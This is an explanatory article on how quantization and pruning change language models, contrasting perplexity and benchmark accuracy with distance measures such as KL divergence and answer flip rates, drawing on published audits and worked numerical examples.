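# Why perplexity and average benchmark scores miss what compression changes in a language model

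## How language models are compressed and how the result is usually checked

Model compression makes a trained language model smaller, so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster. Developers do this mostly by storing the model's numbers less precisely, and sometimes by deleting some of them. The smaller copy never behaves exactly like the original, so developers must decide whether it is good enough to use. They have usually done so by measuring how well the copy predicts ordinary text and how many questions it answers correctly on standard tests. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that two models can match on both measures and still behave differently.

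### From a text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of fixed numbers, the model's weights, whose values come from training. At the end the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

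$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To write, the software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps, which Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

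where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the passage before position $t$. Changing the weights changes the scores, and so the probabilities at every step.

### Why people compress models

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 350 GB according to *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023). *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) gives 326 GB because it counts in multiples of 1,024. Either is more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold, and even Nvidia's later B200 has only 192 GB of memory. Frantar and colleagues got Meta's OPT-175B, a model of the same size, to run on one processor by quantizing it.

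The other reason to compress a model is speed. The processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and Lin and colleagues found that this fetching limits how fast a model writes more than the arithmetic does, so smaller weights make writing faster. The *quantize* guide for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file is 14.96 GiB and the model writes 29 tokens a second. In a popular format of just under 5 bits per weight, the file is 4.58 GiB and the model writes 72 tokens a second. However, the smaller version reads a prompt slightly more slowly, at 822 tokens a second against 923.

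Compression also determines where a model can run. Lin and colleagues ran a compressed model with 13 billion weights at 30 tokens a second on a laptop graphics chip with 8 GB of memory. The 16-bit version would need about 26 GB. A model on the user's machine works offline and keeps private text off other people's servers.

### Quantization, pruning and the rest

Quantization means storing a model's weights, or its working memory, as numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen different values. The simplest method takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value in it, and divides that into equal steps. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, for $N$ bits,

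$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the weight with the largest absolute value in a group is −0.8. With four bits, the step $\Delta$ is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, and the sixteen available values run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.237 is 2.37 steps, which rounds to 2. The file stores the integer 2 and one copy of the step for the whole group (128 weights in many of Lin and colleagues' experiments). When the program needs the weight, it multiplies 2 by the step and gets 0.2, an error of 0.037. Any weight in the group with an absolute value below 0.05 becomes zero. With eight bits, the step would be one-sixteenth as large.

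Rounding one weight is harmless, but a model has billions of weights, and the better-known methods differ in how they limit the total damage. GPTQ rounds weights one after another and, after each, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on a small sample of tuning text as close as possible to the original. AWQ finds the roughly 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides their inputs by the same factor. This reduces the rounding error where it would affect the output most.

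GGUF often appears in the same lists, but it is a file format, not a way of rounding. The developers of GGML, the library llama.cpp is built on, designed it so that one file holds everything needed to load a model. The format supports many quantized types, according to the *GGUF* page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Two GGUF files of the same model can therefore differ a good deal in precision. By default, llama.cpp also mixes precisions across the weight tables within a single file, which is why its "4-bit" format averages 4.89 bits.

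Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes them. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested Wanda, which prunes individual weights, and SliceGPT, which drops whole rows and columns from each weight matrix.

Compression can also remove entire layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues look for a run of layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as its input, remove those layers, and if necessary train the model a little more to repair the damage.

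KV-cache quantization compresses the keys and values, the intermediate results a model stores for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and leaves the weights unchanged. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users a server handles at once. *KIVI* (2024) introduced a method that stores the cache in 2 bits per number, grouping keys and values differently because their numbers are distributed differently. The paper reports 2.6 times less peak memory, weights included, with almost the same quality on Llama, Falcon and Mistral models.

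### The two usual scores

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* has the standard definition, for a text of tokens $x_0, \dots, x_t$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the token that actually comes next at each position. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token probability 1 would score 1. A perplexity of 4 is often compared to choosing among four equally likely tokens. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka treats this as an intuition only, since real distributions vary widely from one position to the next.

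An example with two positions and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, shows what goes into the number. The correct token is A both times. The original model gives A a probability of 0.4 at both positions, so its perplexity is 1 / √(0.4 × 0.4) = 2.5. The compressed model gives A 0.2 and then 0.8. Its perplexity is 1 / √(0.2 × 0.8), which is also 2.5. Perplexity depends only on the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, and a loss at one position can pay for a gain at another, as Dutta and colleagues argue it does in real quantized models. (A coin toss between A and B would score 2, so both of these models are bad, and equally so.)

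Perplexity is the default check. Contributors to llama.cpp use it to judge how much a quantized file has lost against the 16-bit one, by convention measuring it on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, explains how to compute perplexity after quantizing a model. A footnote describes the usual test text as a poor one for instruction-tuned models but common and easy to get. Research papers use perplexity too. Lin and colleagues showed that plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, from 10.86 to 23.54, while with AWQ it was only 11.39.

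Perplexity scores are comparable only when everything except the compression stays fixed. In a Hugging Face demonstration, the large version of GPT-2 scores 19.44 on a text when the script cuts it into separate blocks, and 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap by half, which gives the model more context. This three-point difference comes from the procedure alone and is several times the increase that AWQ's 3-bit rounding caused in OPT-6.7B. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, but an ordinary quantized copy uses the same tokenizer as its original, so perplexity is better suited to comparing the two than to comparing unrelated models.

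Multiple-choice accuracy is the other score. For $M$ questions it is the share on which the model's answer $\hat{y}_m$ equals the correct answer $y_m$:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_m = y_m\}$$

In multiple-choice tests, the model usually doesn't write an answer. On MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question, the test software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and picks the highest. When the options are phrases, the software scores each phrase and typically corrects for length. This involves no random sampling, so Rababah and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs.

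If the two positions above were two-option questions, the original model would score 0 out of 2 and the compressed model 1 out of 2, because the compressed model's probability for A rose above one half at the second position. Accuracy would rise with no change in perplexity. Accuracy can also miss changes in individual answers. Rababah and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that scores 75% both before and after quantization, although 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Questions that exactly one of the two models gets right are called answer flips, and here they make up 30% of the test.

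Perplexity can also worsen while benchmark accuracy barely changes. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of their models, accuracy on MMLU and on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, stayed almost the same even after many layers were gone. Next-token loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on web text, however, rose in proportion to the share of layers removed.

### Measuring the distance from the original

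A different kind of measurement leaves the correct token out of it and asks how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Both models must then face the same situation at every position, and teacher forcing arranges this. The software feeds both models one fixed text and records, at each position $i$, what each predicts after the same preceding tokens:

$$P_i(v) = p_{\mathrm{orig}}(v \mid x_{<i}), \qquad Q_i(v) = p_{\mathrm{comp}}(v \mid x_{<i})$$

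In teacher forcing, both models predict each next token of the same text, so their predictions can be compared at every position. If each model wrote its own text, positions after the first differing token would no longer be comparable. However, teacher forcing cannot show how one early difference grows into a different answer. The tool documented in llama.cpp's *Perplexity* guide uses this method. It runs the 16-bit model over a text and saves its scores for every position, in a file of 37 GiB for Llama 3 on Wikitext-2, then runs the quantized model over the same text and compares the two.

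KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages, over the original's probabilities, the log-ratio between the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_v P_i(v)\,\ln\frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, and runs from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_i, Q_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\right|$$

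A token flip is a position where the two models rank different tokens first. Over a text of $T$ positions the flip rate is

$$\mathrm{Flip} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_v P_i(v) \neq \arg\max_v Q_i(v)\}$$

One minus this rate is top-token agreement, which llama.cpp prints under the label "Same top p". All three measures pick up the change that perplexity missed in the two-position example:

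| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's probabilities for A and B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | perplexity 2.5 |
| Compressed model's probabilities for A and B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | perplexity 2.5 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.38 | mean 0.24 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.40 | mean 0.30 |
| Top token, original and compressed | B, B | B, A | flip rate 50% |

At the first position, for instance, KL divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.277 − 0.173, or about 0.10. From the first position to the second, total variation doubles while KL divergence nearly quadruples, because KL divergence grows steeply when the compressed model gives little probability to a token that was likely under the original, as happens when B drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Swapping the two models would change the mean KL divergence to 0.21 but leave total variation the same. The first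 position has no token flip because B was already the most likely token and its probability rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers disagree about how to judge whether a compressed model is fit to use. Frantar and colleagues, who call perplexity "a very stringent accuracy metric", judge by scores. In their view, a compressed model that predicts text and answers questions as well as the original has lost nothing important. Dutta and colleagues judge by distance from the original. Because a compressed model is meant to replace the original, they count any departure from it, even one that doesn't change the score. A third view is that neither a score nor a distance can show whether a compressed model has kept a particular behaviour, such as doing arithmetic or refusing a harmful request, and that each behaviour has to be tested directly.

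## The case for trusting perplexity and benchmark accuracy

People who judge a compressed model by its scores argue that users want a model that works well. Someone who asks for a summary or a Python function doesn't need the exact words the 16-bit original would have produced. The original also makes mistakes. In *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 68.3% of MMLU questions correctly at 16 bits, so a compressed copy that matched it exactly would also get almost a third of the questions wrong.

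### Quality as the goal

Kurtić and colleagues, most of them at Red Hat, gave original and quantized Llama-3.1 models the same 500 difficult chat requests and had every model always pick its most probable token. For the models with 70 and 405 billion weights, the overlap in single words between the original and quantized models' answers averaged 0.7 out of 1. A stricter score that also requires the same word order averaged 0.56. Two scores of similarity in meaning, computed by smaller neural networks, averaged 0.93 and 0.96. The 8-billion-weight model's wording changed more (0.62 and 0.46), but its meaning scores were nearly the same (0.92 and 0.95). The meaning scores are coarse, since a wrong digit or a missing "not" barely changes them, but they support the claim that a compressed model mostly gives the same answer in other words.

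Often the buyer has no particular original in mind anyway. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, framed the choice as one about a memory budget. A model with 60 billion weights at 4 bits takes up as much memory as one with 30 billion weights at 8 bits, and the user wants to know which is better. Distance from the original can't settle that, because the two have different originals, and a near-perfect copy of the weaker model may still be the worse buy. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, have a real example. Llama-2-13B needs 6.5 GB at 4 bits and averaged 57.8 across six standard tests with AWQ. Llama-2-7B at 16 bits needs 14 GB and averaged 53.1. (The smaller model did stay ahead on following instructions and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.)

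The scores are also easy to compute. Perplexity takes one pass over a text and no human graders, and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found it steady enough that a small number of samples would reproduce their results. The savings from compression are large. Kurtić and colleagues could serve the 405-billion-weight Llama on 4 graphics processors at 4 bits, where the 16-bit version took 16. When they processed one request at a time, the cost per request fell by a factor of five to seven. On this view, that saving is worth losing half a point on a benchmark, even if the compressed model's sentences differ from the original's.

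### How the main methods won acceptance

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ mainly by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and web pages, because they considered perplexity "particularly sensitive to model quantization". On the Wikipedia text, GPTQ at 4 bits raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, which is worse than the uncompressed OPT-13B (10.13), a model with a thirteenth of the weights. They also used ordinary tests such as LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The original model got 75.6% right, the GPTQ copy 76.8% and the plainly rounded copy 71.3%. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that they kept to the leading accuracy measures and call for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary ones, particularly bias.

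*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addressed the harder problem of rounding both weights and activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, to 8 bits. A few channels of activations hold values about 100 times larger than the rest, so a single step size that covers them all leaves the ordinary values only two or three levels. With this simple rounding, OPT-66B's average on four tests fell from 69.5% to about 33%. SmoothQuant rescales activations and weights against each other, as AWQ later did, to make both easier to round.

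To check the result, Xiao and colleagues ran OPT and BLOOM models on seven tests and measured perplexity. They wrote that they cared about the change after compression, not the absolute value. Absolute values differ between papers. Before compression, OPT-175B has a perplexity of 10.99 on WikiText in their paper and 8.34 in Frantar and colleagues' paper. Xiao and colleagues reported that OPT-175B, which averaged 66.9% on the seven tests at 16 bits, kept its accuracy at 8 bits. They used other tests for GLM-130B because some of the usual ones had been in its training data.

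Lin and colleagues also relied on perplexity for AWQ, citing Dettmers and Zettlemoyer for the claim that it "can stably reflect the LLM's performance". Compressing Llama-2-70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 3.32 to 3.41. They added some tests closer to real use. In one, GPT-4 compared the original and compressed chat models' answers to 80 questions, judging each pair in both orders because it tended to favour whichever answer came first. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a 7-billion-weight coding model solved 38.5% at 16 bits, 40.6% after AWQ and 32.0% after GPTQ. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025), a study of the code that quantized models write, gives this lead on MBPP as one reason for choosing AWQ.

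### What the large audits found

The papers above each promote a method, so broader comparisons carry more weight. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on five families of models, from 19 million to 176 billion weights, at 3 to 16 bits per weight. They measured perplexity on web text and average accuracy on four tests. For a fixed total number of bits, 4 bits per weight gave the best accuracy in almost every case. Between 6 and 8 bits, they found no significant loss compared with 16 bits. At 3 bits accuracy fell, and the largest OPT and Pythia models scored about 35%, close to guessing. The 4-bit result is about the best way to use a fixed amount of memory, so it doesn't mean that a 4-bit copy matches its own 16-bit original.

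They also found that perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across all those experiments, and concluded that perplexity is "sufficient and preferable" for evaluation. They prefer it because it is less noisy. A test question counts only as right or wrong, while every token in a text adds a graded amount to perplexity, so even a small change affects it. When they compared number formats, perplexity consistently ranked the same one first, while accuracy sometimes ranked another higher.

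The correlation is strong, but it covers models that differ in size by a factor of about 9,000, along with 3-bit copies that had collapsed. Over a range that wide, almost any two sensible measures of quality would agree. The correlation is much weaker evidence that perplexity can separate a good 4-bit copy from a slightly worse one.

Kurtić and colleagues tested that narrower range with over 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1-Instruct in its three sizes and three compressed formats: 8-bit floating-point numbers for weights and activations, 8-bit integers for both, and 4-bit integers for the weights alone. They report "recovery", the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, recovery averaged 99.75% at 8 bits and 99.36% at 4 bits. The table shows the scores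 before and after 4-bit quantization.

| Llama-3.1-Instruct | Leaderboard, version 1 | Leaderboard, version 2 (harder) | Win rate in chat, as judged by a model | Python problems solved (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 74.1 → 73.1 | 27.6 → 26.5 | 25.8 → 24.0 | 67.3 → 67.1 |
| 70 billion | 84.4 → 84.0 | 41.7 → 40.6 | 57.0 → 56.3 | 79.7 → 80.5 |
| 405 billion | 86.8 → 86.8 | 48.7 → 48.2 | 67.4 → 66.5 | 86.8 → 85.1 |

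The second version of the leaderboard is the fairer test, because Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantization settings on the first. On the second, the 4-bit models recovered 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9% of each original model's score, from the smallest model to the largest. For the chat requests, the 95% confidence intervals of the original and compressed models always overlapped. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write out long chains of reasoning, with 20 sampled answers per question. Recovery was mostly above 99%, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, recovered only 93.5% at 4 bits.

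Lee and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets and found the same dependence on size. The 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights stayed within 0.3 points of the original on the first leaderboard. A 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2 with 1 billion weights lost 10 points there, and it scored 8.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 33.4% for the original. Lee and colleagues note that perplexity alone doesn't reveal such losses, which is a reason to use perplexity and benchmark accuracy together.

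The two audits report different results for the largest Llama. Lee and colleagues found that the 405-billion-weight model averaged 35.6 on the harder leaderboard when stored as 8-bit integers with SmoothQuant, against 46.4 for the 8-bit floating-point copy. Kurtić and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own settings and found a gap of 0.7 points. They attributed the larger loss to poor tuning. If they are right, a buyer can learn little from the number of bits without a test of the particular file. An ordinary benchmark would have been enough to reject the bad file, which scored 18.2 against 59.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

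At 4 bits, Lee and colleagues ranked AWQ ahead of GPTQ, but Kurtić and colleagues found the two nearly tied on academic tests and GPTQ ahead on chat and coding, by 2.9 points on average for the smallest Llama. They attribute GPTQ's better results to better tuning text and a better choice of rounding range. Dan Alistarh co-wrote both the GPTQ paper and Kurtić's audit, which is a reason for some caution about the audit's findings. But the disagreement is over a few points, and neither result puts a well-made 4-bit copy of a large model far below its original.

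Neither audit covers models newer than early 2025. For models that developers release already quantized, the nearest thing to a check involves Meta's own compressed version of the 405-billion-weight Llama. Many people distrusted it at first, but according to Kurtić and colleagues, it later performed almost as well as the original on LMSYS Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one.

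### What perplexity catches

Perplexity works best for detecting severe damage. When Lin and colleagues compressed OPT-2.7B to 2 bits by plain rounding, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.47 to 193,210. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in OPT's vocabulary would score about 50,000. The 2-bit copy scored much worse because it gave high probability to wrong tokens. GPTQ reduced the perplexity to 28.15, and AWQ combined with GPTQ reduced it to 25.70. Both are still about twice the original's, which makes it clear that 2-bit compression did this model a lot of harm.

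Benchmark results confirm that a model with such high perplexity is badly damaged. When Frantar and colleagues rounded OPT-175B to 3 bits with the plain method, its perplexity rose to about 7,300 and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell to zero. With GPTQ at 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 and accuracy was 76.2%, slightly higher than the original model's accuracy.

For someone who builds compressed models, the more useful example is a recipe that works on one model and fails on the next. Plain 4-bit rounding raised OPT-30B's perplexity only from 9.56 to 10.98, and OPT-175B's from 8.34 to 10.54. On OPT-66B, which is between them in size, the same procedure gave a perplexity of 110. Frantar and colleagues suspect the cause is a large share of dead units in that model's early layers. Nobody would have guessed this failure from the file size or the number of bits, but a short perplexity run exposes it.

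Perplexity can also expose bad tuning text if the test text differs from it. Lin and colleagues tuned 3-bit copies of OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or emails from the energy company Enron, then measured perplexity on the emails. The GPTQ copy tuned on emails scored 45.5, and the one tuned on abstracts did worse, at 50.4. With AWQ the difference was only 0.5. Testing each copy only on the kind of text used to tune it would have hidden GPTQ's sensitivity to the tuning text.

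### When the scores are enough

The critics of this view don't reject the scores. Rababah and colleagues offer their own measure, the share of questions that both models get right, as a complement to accuracy and perplexity. In their hypothetical case, the compressed model gains as many correct answers as it loses, so its average score matches the original's. A buyer who needs only that average can use the compressed model without any loss. For example, a company that sorts old support messages by topic, and for which every mistake is equally bad, doesn't care which messages are missorted.

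The buyer's task must also resemble the test. Even defenders such as Kurtić and colleagues say their audit doesn't settle how compression affects languages other than English or specialised uses, and they expect that the loss could vary a good deal between languages. They also didn't examine compression of the KV cache. A score on English exam questions therefore supports using a compressed model on similar English questions, and supports other uses only to the extent that they require the same abilities.

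When a model scores high both before and after compression, the scores also limit how many individual answers can have flipped. Every flip requires one of the two models to be wrong, so there can't be more flips than the two models' mistakes added together. In the tests of Kurtić and colleagues, the 405-billion-weight Llama scored 96.0% on GSM8K at 16 bits and 96.3% at 4 bits, so answers can have flipped on at most 7.7% of the problems. The limit loosens quickly as scores fall. The smallest Llama scored 68.3% on MMLU before 4-bit quantization and 66.9% after, which would allow flips on as many as 65% of the questions.

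## The case for comparing each answer with the original model's

A limit on how many answers can have flipped is only a worst case. Finding out how many did flip requires comparing the two models' answers question by question. Dutta and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, did this for models from four families and found many more changes than one would expect from the scores. They argue that a compressed model should have to pass this kind of test as well as the usual ones.

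### The drop-in replacement

Dutta and colleagues argue that a developer who quantizes a model wants the same model at a lower cost, a "drop-in replacement" that users shouldn't notice. They classify accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, and KL divergence and answer flips as distance metrics. If the aim is a faithful copy, distance metrics measure success more directly. They would still keep the usual scores, which they call "necessary but not sufficient".

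The argument is strongest when someone has already relied on the original. Suppose a company has tried a 16-bit model on its own documents, adjusted its prompts to suit the model and noted which questions the model tends to get wrong. After the company switches to a compressed copy, each changed answer makes some of that work out of date, even if the new answer is right. A buyer who tests only the compressed copy has no such work to lose, and so has much less reason to care about the original.

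Dutta and colleagues do not count changes from one wrong answer to another, for two reasons. When a model writes its answer freely, two wrong answers almost never match word for word, so nearly every such pair would count as a change. In multiple-choice tests, users may not care which wrong option a model picks. Including these changes would raise the count by 43% on MMLU and 19% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

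### How many answers changed

The main experiments used chat versions of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI (6 and 34 billion). Dutta and colleagues compressed them in six ways: GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, SmoothQuant at 8 bits, and the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of bitsandbytes, an open-source library. The ten tasks included MMLU, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Each cell in the table shows the change in MMLU accuracy in points, then the percentage of questions with an answer flip.

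| Chat model | Accuracy at 16 bits | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.21 | +0.08 / 0.60 | −0.30 / 4.15 | −2.36 / 13.62 | −0.62 / 7.50 | −0.58 / 8.26 | −1.51 / 10.65 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.54 | +0.07 / 0.43 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −1.34 / 8.65 | −0.15 / 6.36 | −0.14 / 6.49 | −1.31 / 8.09 |
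| Llama-2-70B | 63.17 | −0.01 / 0.26 | −0.55 / 3.32 | −0.24 / 3.73 | −0.76 / 4.05 | −0.45 / 4.26 | −0.78 / 5.65 |
| Yi-6B | 62.95 | +0.15 / 1.40 | 0.00 / 3.62 | no result | −1.00 / 7.66 | −1.53 / 9.36 | −2.07 / 10.90 |
| Yi-34B | 74.89 | +0.03 / 1.05 | +0.05 / 2.51 | no result | −0.68 / 4.47 | −1.71 / 7.05 | −1.57 / 7.44 |

Dutta and colleagues sum up the accuracy changes as 0 to 2 points. The SmoothQuant copy of Llama-2-7B had the largest flip rate, 13.62%, but it also lost 2.36 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would have raised some suspicion. Accuracy would have missed the changes on PIQA, where three copies of Llama-2-7B scored exactly the same as the original but flipped 3.8%, 4.9% and 6.1% of the answers. Compression can also leave nearly every answer alone, since GPTQ at 8 bits flipped at most 1.4% on MMLU. A flip rate of 8% therefore reflects something about the particular copy.

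The shares of answers lost and gained can be calculated from the flip rate and the change in accuracy in each cell. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), a paper on compressing models that read images, explains that the flip rate is the sum of the two shares, and the change in accuracy is the gained share minus the lost share. The SmoothQuant copy of Llama-2-7B, with a flip rate of 13.62% and an accuracy change of −2.36 points, therefore lost 8.0% of the answers and gained 5.6%. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-13B lost 3.3% and gained 3.2%.

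Pruning and layer removal showed the same pattern in a smaller set of tests. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of Llama-2-13B's final layers, its MMLU accuracy hardly changed while flips rose almost linearly. With Wanda, flips rose steadily with the share of weights pruned. SliceGPT caused a significant number of flips even when it removed very little.

The finding also extends beyond text. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, compressed a model that answers questions about pictures to 4 bits. Although its accuracy barely changed, 265 of its 9,000 answers (2.9%) flipped.

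### Hard tasks, easy tasks and model size

Flips are more common where the original model does worse. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes mode, the five chat models flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of their answers on MMLU but only 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, where they scored higher. (Dutta and colleagues quote 8–16% for MMLU in their discussion, which matches their counts with wrong-to-wrong changes included.) Larger models also flip less. In the same 4-bit mode, Llama-2's flip rate on MMLU fell from 10.7% to 8.1% to 5.7% as the model grew, and the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2 fell from 14.4% with 1.5 billion weights to 3.4% with 72 billion. Larger models also score higher, so both patterns could arise because stronger models have low confidence on fewer questions.

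The contrast is sharpest between GSM8K and TriviaQA, two tasks in which the model writes its answer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the 8-bit copy of the Llama-2-70B base model scored 54.3% against the original's 54.6%, yet 14.3% of the answers flipped. The 4-bit copy scored 52.5%, with 18.5% flipped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 2.1% of answers flipped for the 8-bit copy and 4.3% for the 4-bit copy.

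A trivia answer is a few words long, while a GSM8K answer is a chain of small calculations, each depending on the ones before it. Dutta and colleagues looked at examples from Llama-3-8B and its 4-bit copy. In a problem about how much crêpe paper would go around a 20-by-15-foot fence, the original correctly added the sides to get 70 feet, but the copy multiplied them and answered 300. In another, the original found that a farmer had nine eggs to sell but didn't multiply by the $2 price, and the copy did. The 4-bit copy sometimes restated a problem repeatedly and never answered. The original gave no valid answer to 2.0% of problems, compared with 2.4% for the 8-bit copy and 3.7% for the 4-bit copy.

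In all these tests, the models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause flips. With sampling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct flipped 23.5% of its answers between two runs of the same 16-bit model on a test of calling software functions with the correct arguments.

Compression can also lower accuracy. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-3-8B lost 4.5 points on MMLU and 12.9 on GSM8K, so the problem is visible without a distance metric.

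### Longer answers

Most users don't ask multiple-choice questions, so Dutta and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests for free-form text, with GPT-4 scoring each answer out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B chat model scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The original Yi-34B scored 7.39, and its compressed copies scored between 7.05 and 7.34. The losses were larger on the second part of each request, where the 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-70B scored 6.39 and the original scored 7.35.

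The smaller models gave mixed results. Llama-2-13B scored 6.52 at 16 bits and 6.86 after SmoothQuant. Dutta and colleagues attribute the increase to inaccuracy in GPT-4's scoring, since these scores are low overall. The same inaccuracy must affect the larger models' scores. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-70B gave the same answer as the original to nearly every MMLU question but still scored 0.2 lower on MT-Bench, a third of the worst copy's loss.

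Dutta and colleagues also read answers from Llama-2-70B and its 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes copies. They judged the copies significantly worse, although both scored within a point of the original on MMLU. Asked to begin a story with a given sentence, the 4-bit copy began with a different one. Asked to list only books published after 1980, it included some from 1954. They present ten such cases, chosen from about thirty where they noticed similar problems, and acknowledge that this reading is subjective and may not be representative. They describe flips as a warning that may or may not turn into visible damage in a particular use. It is disputed whether a higher flip rate goes with worse answers.

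### Why accuracy stays level

The number of right answers lost to compression is surprisingly close to the number gained. A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of making it right. Accuracy should therefore fall noticeably when many answers change.

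Dutta and colleagues explain the puzzle with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice. Compression shifts the probabilities of the options slightly and by about the same amount on most questions. A small shift can reverse the order of two choices with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36, but not 0.85 and 0.09. Top margins also tend to be smaller when the model's answer is wrong. On MMLU, the top margin of the Llama-2-70B chat model averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

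The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of that model shows how the sums work out. Of the questions the original got right, the copy changed its answer on 5.0%. Of those the original got wrong, it changed its answer on 13.2%. The original was right on 63.2% of the questions and wrong on 36.8%, so

$$\text{lost} \approx 0.632 \times 0.050 \approx 3.2\%, \qquad \text{wrong answers changed} \approx 0.368 \times 0.132 \approx 4.9\%$$

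With a flip rate of 5.65% and an accuracy change of −0.78 points, 2.4% of all answers went from wrong to right. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, rather than the third expected by chance. The likely reason is that the right option is often the model's second choice when its answer is wrong, as Dutta and colleagues imply when they note that the remaining options are not equally likely. If the changed answers had landed at random, the compressed model would have gained only 1.6% and its accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points, twice the actual drop.

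The balance is not guaranteed, because it depends on three quantities that happen to offset one another in models of moderate accuracy. Even in this example, they do not offset one another exactly.

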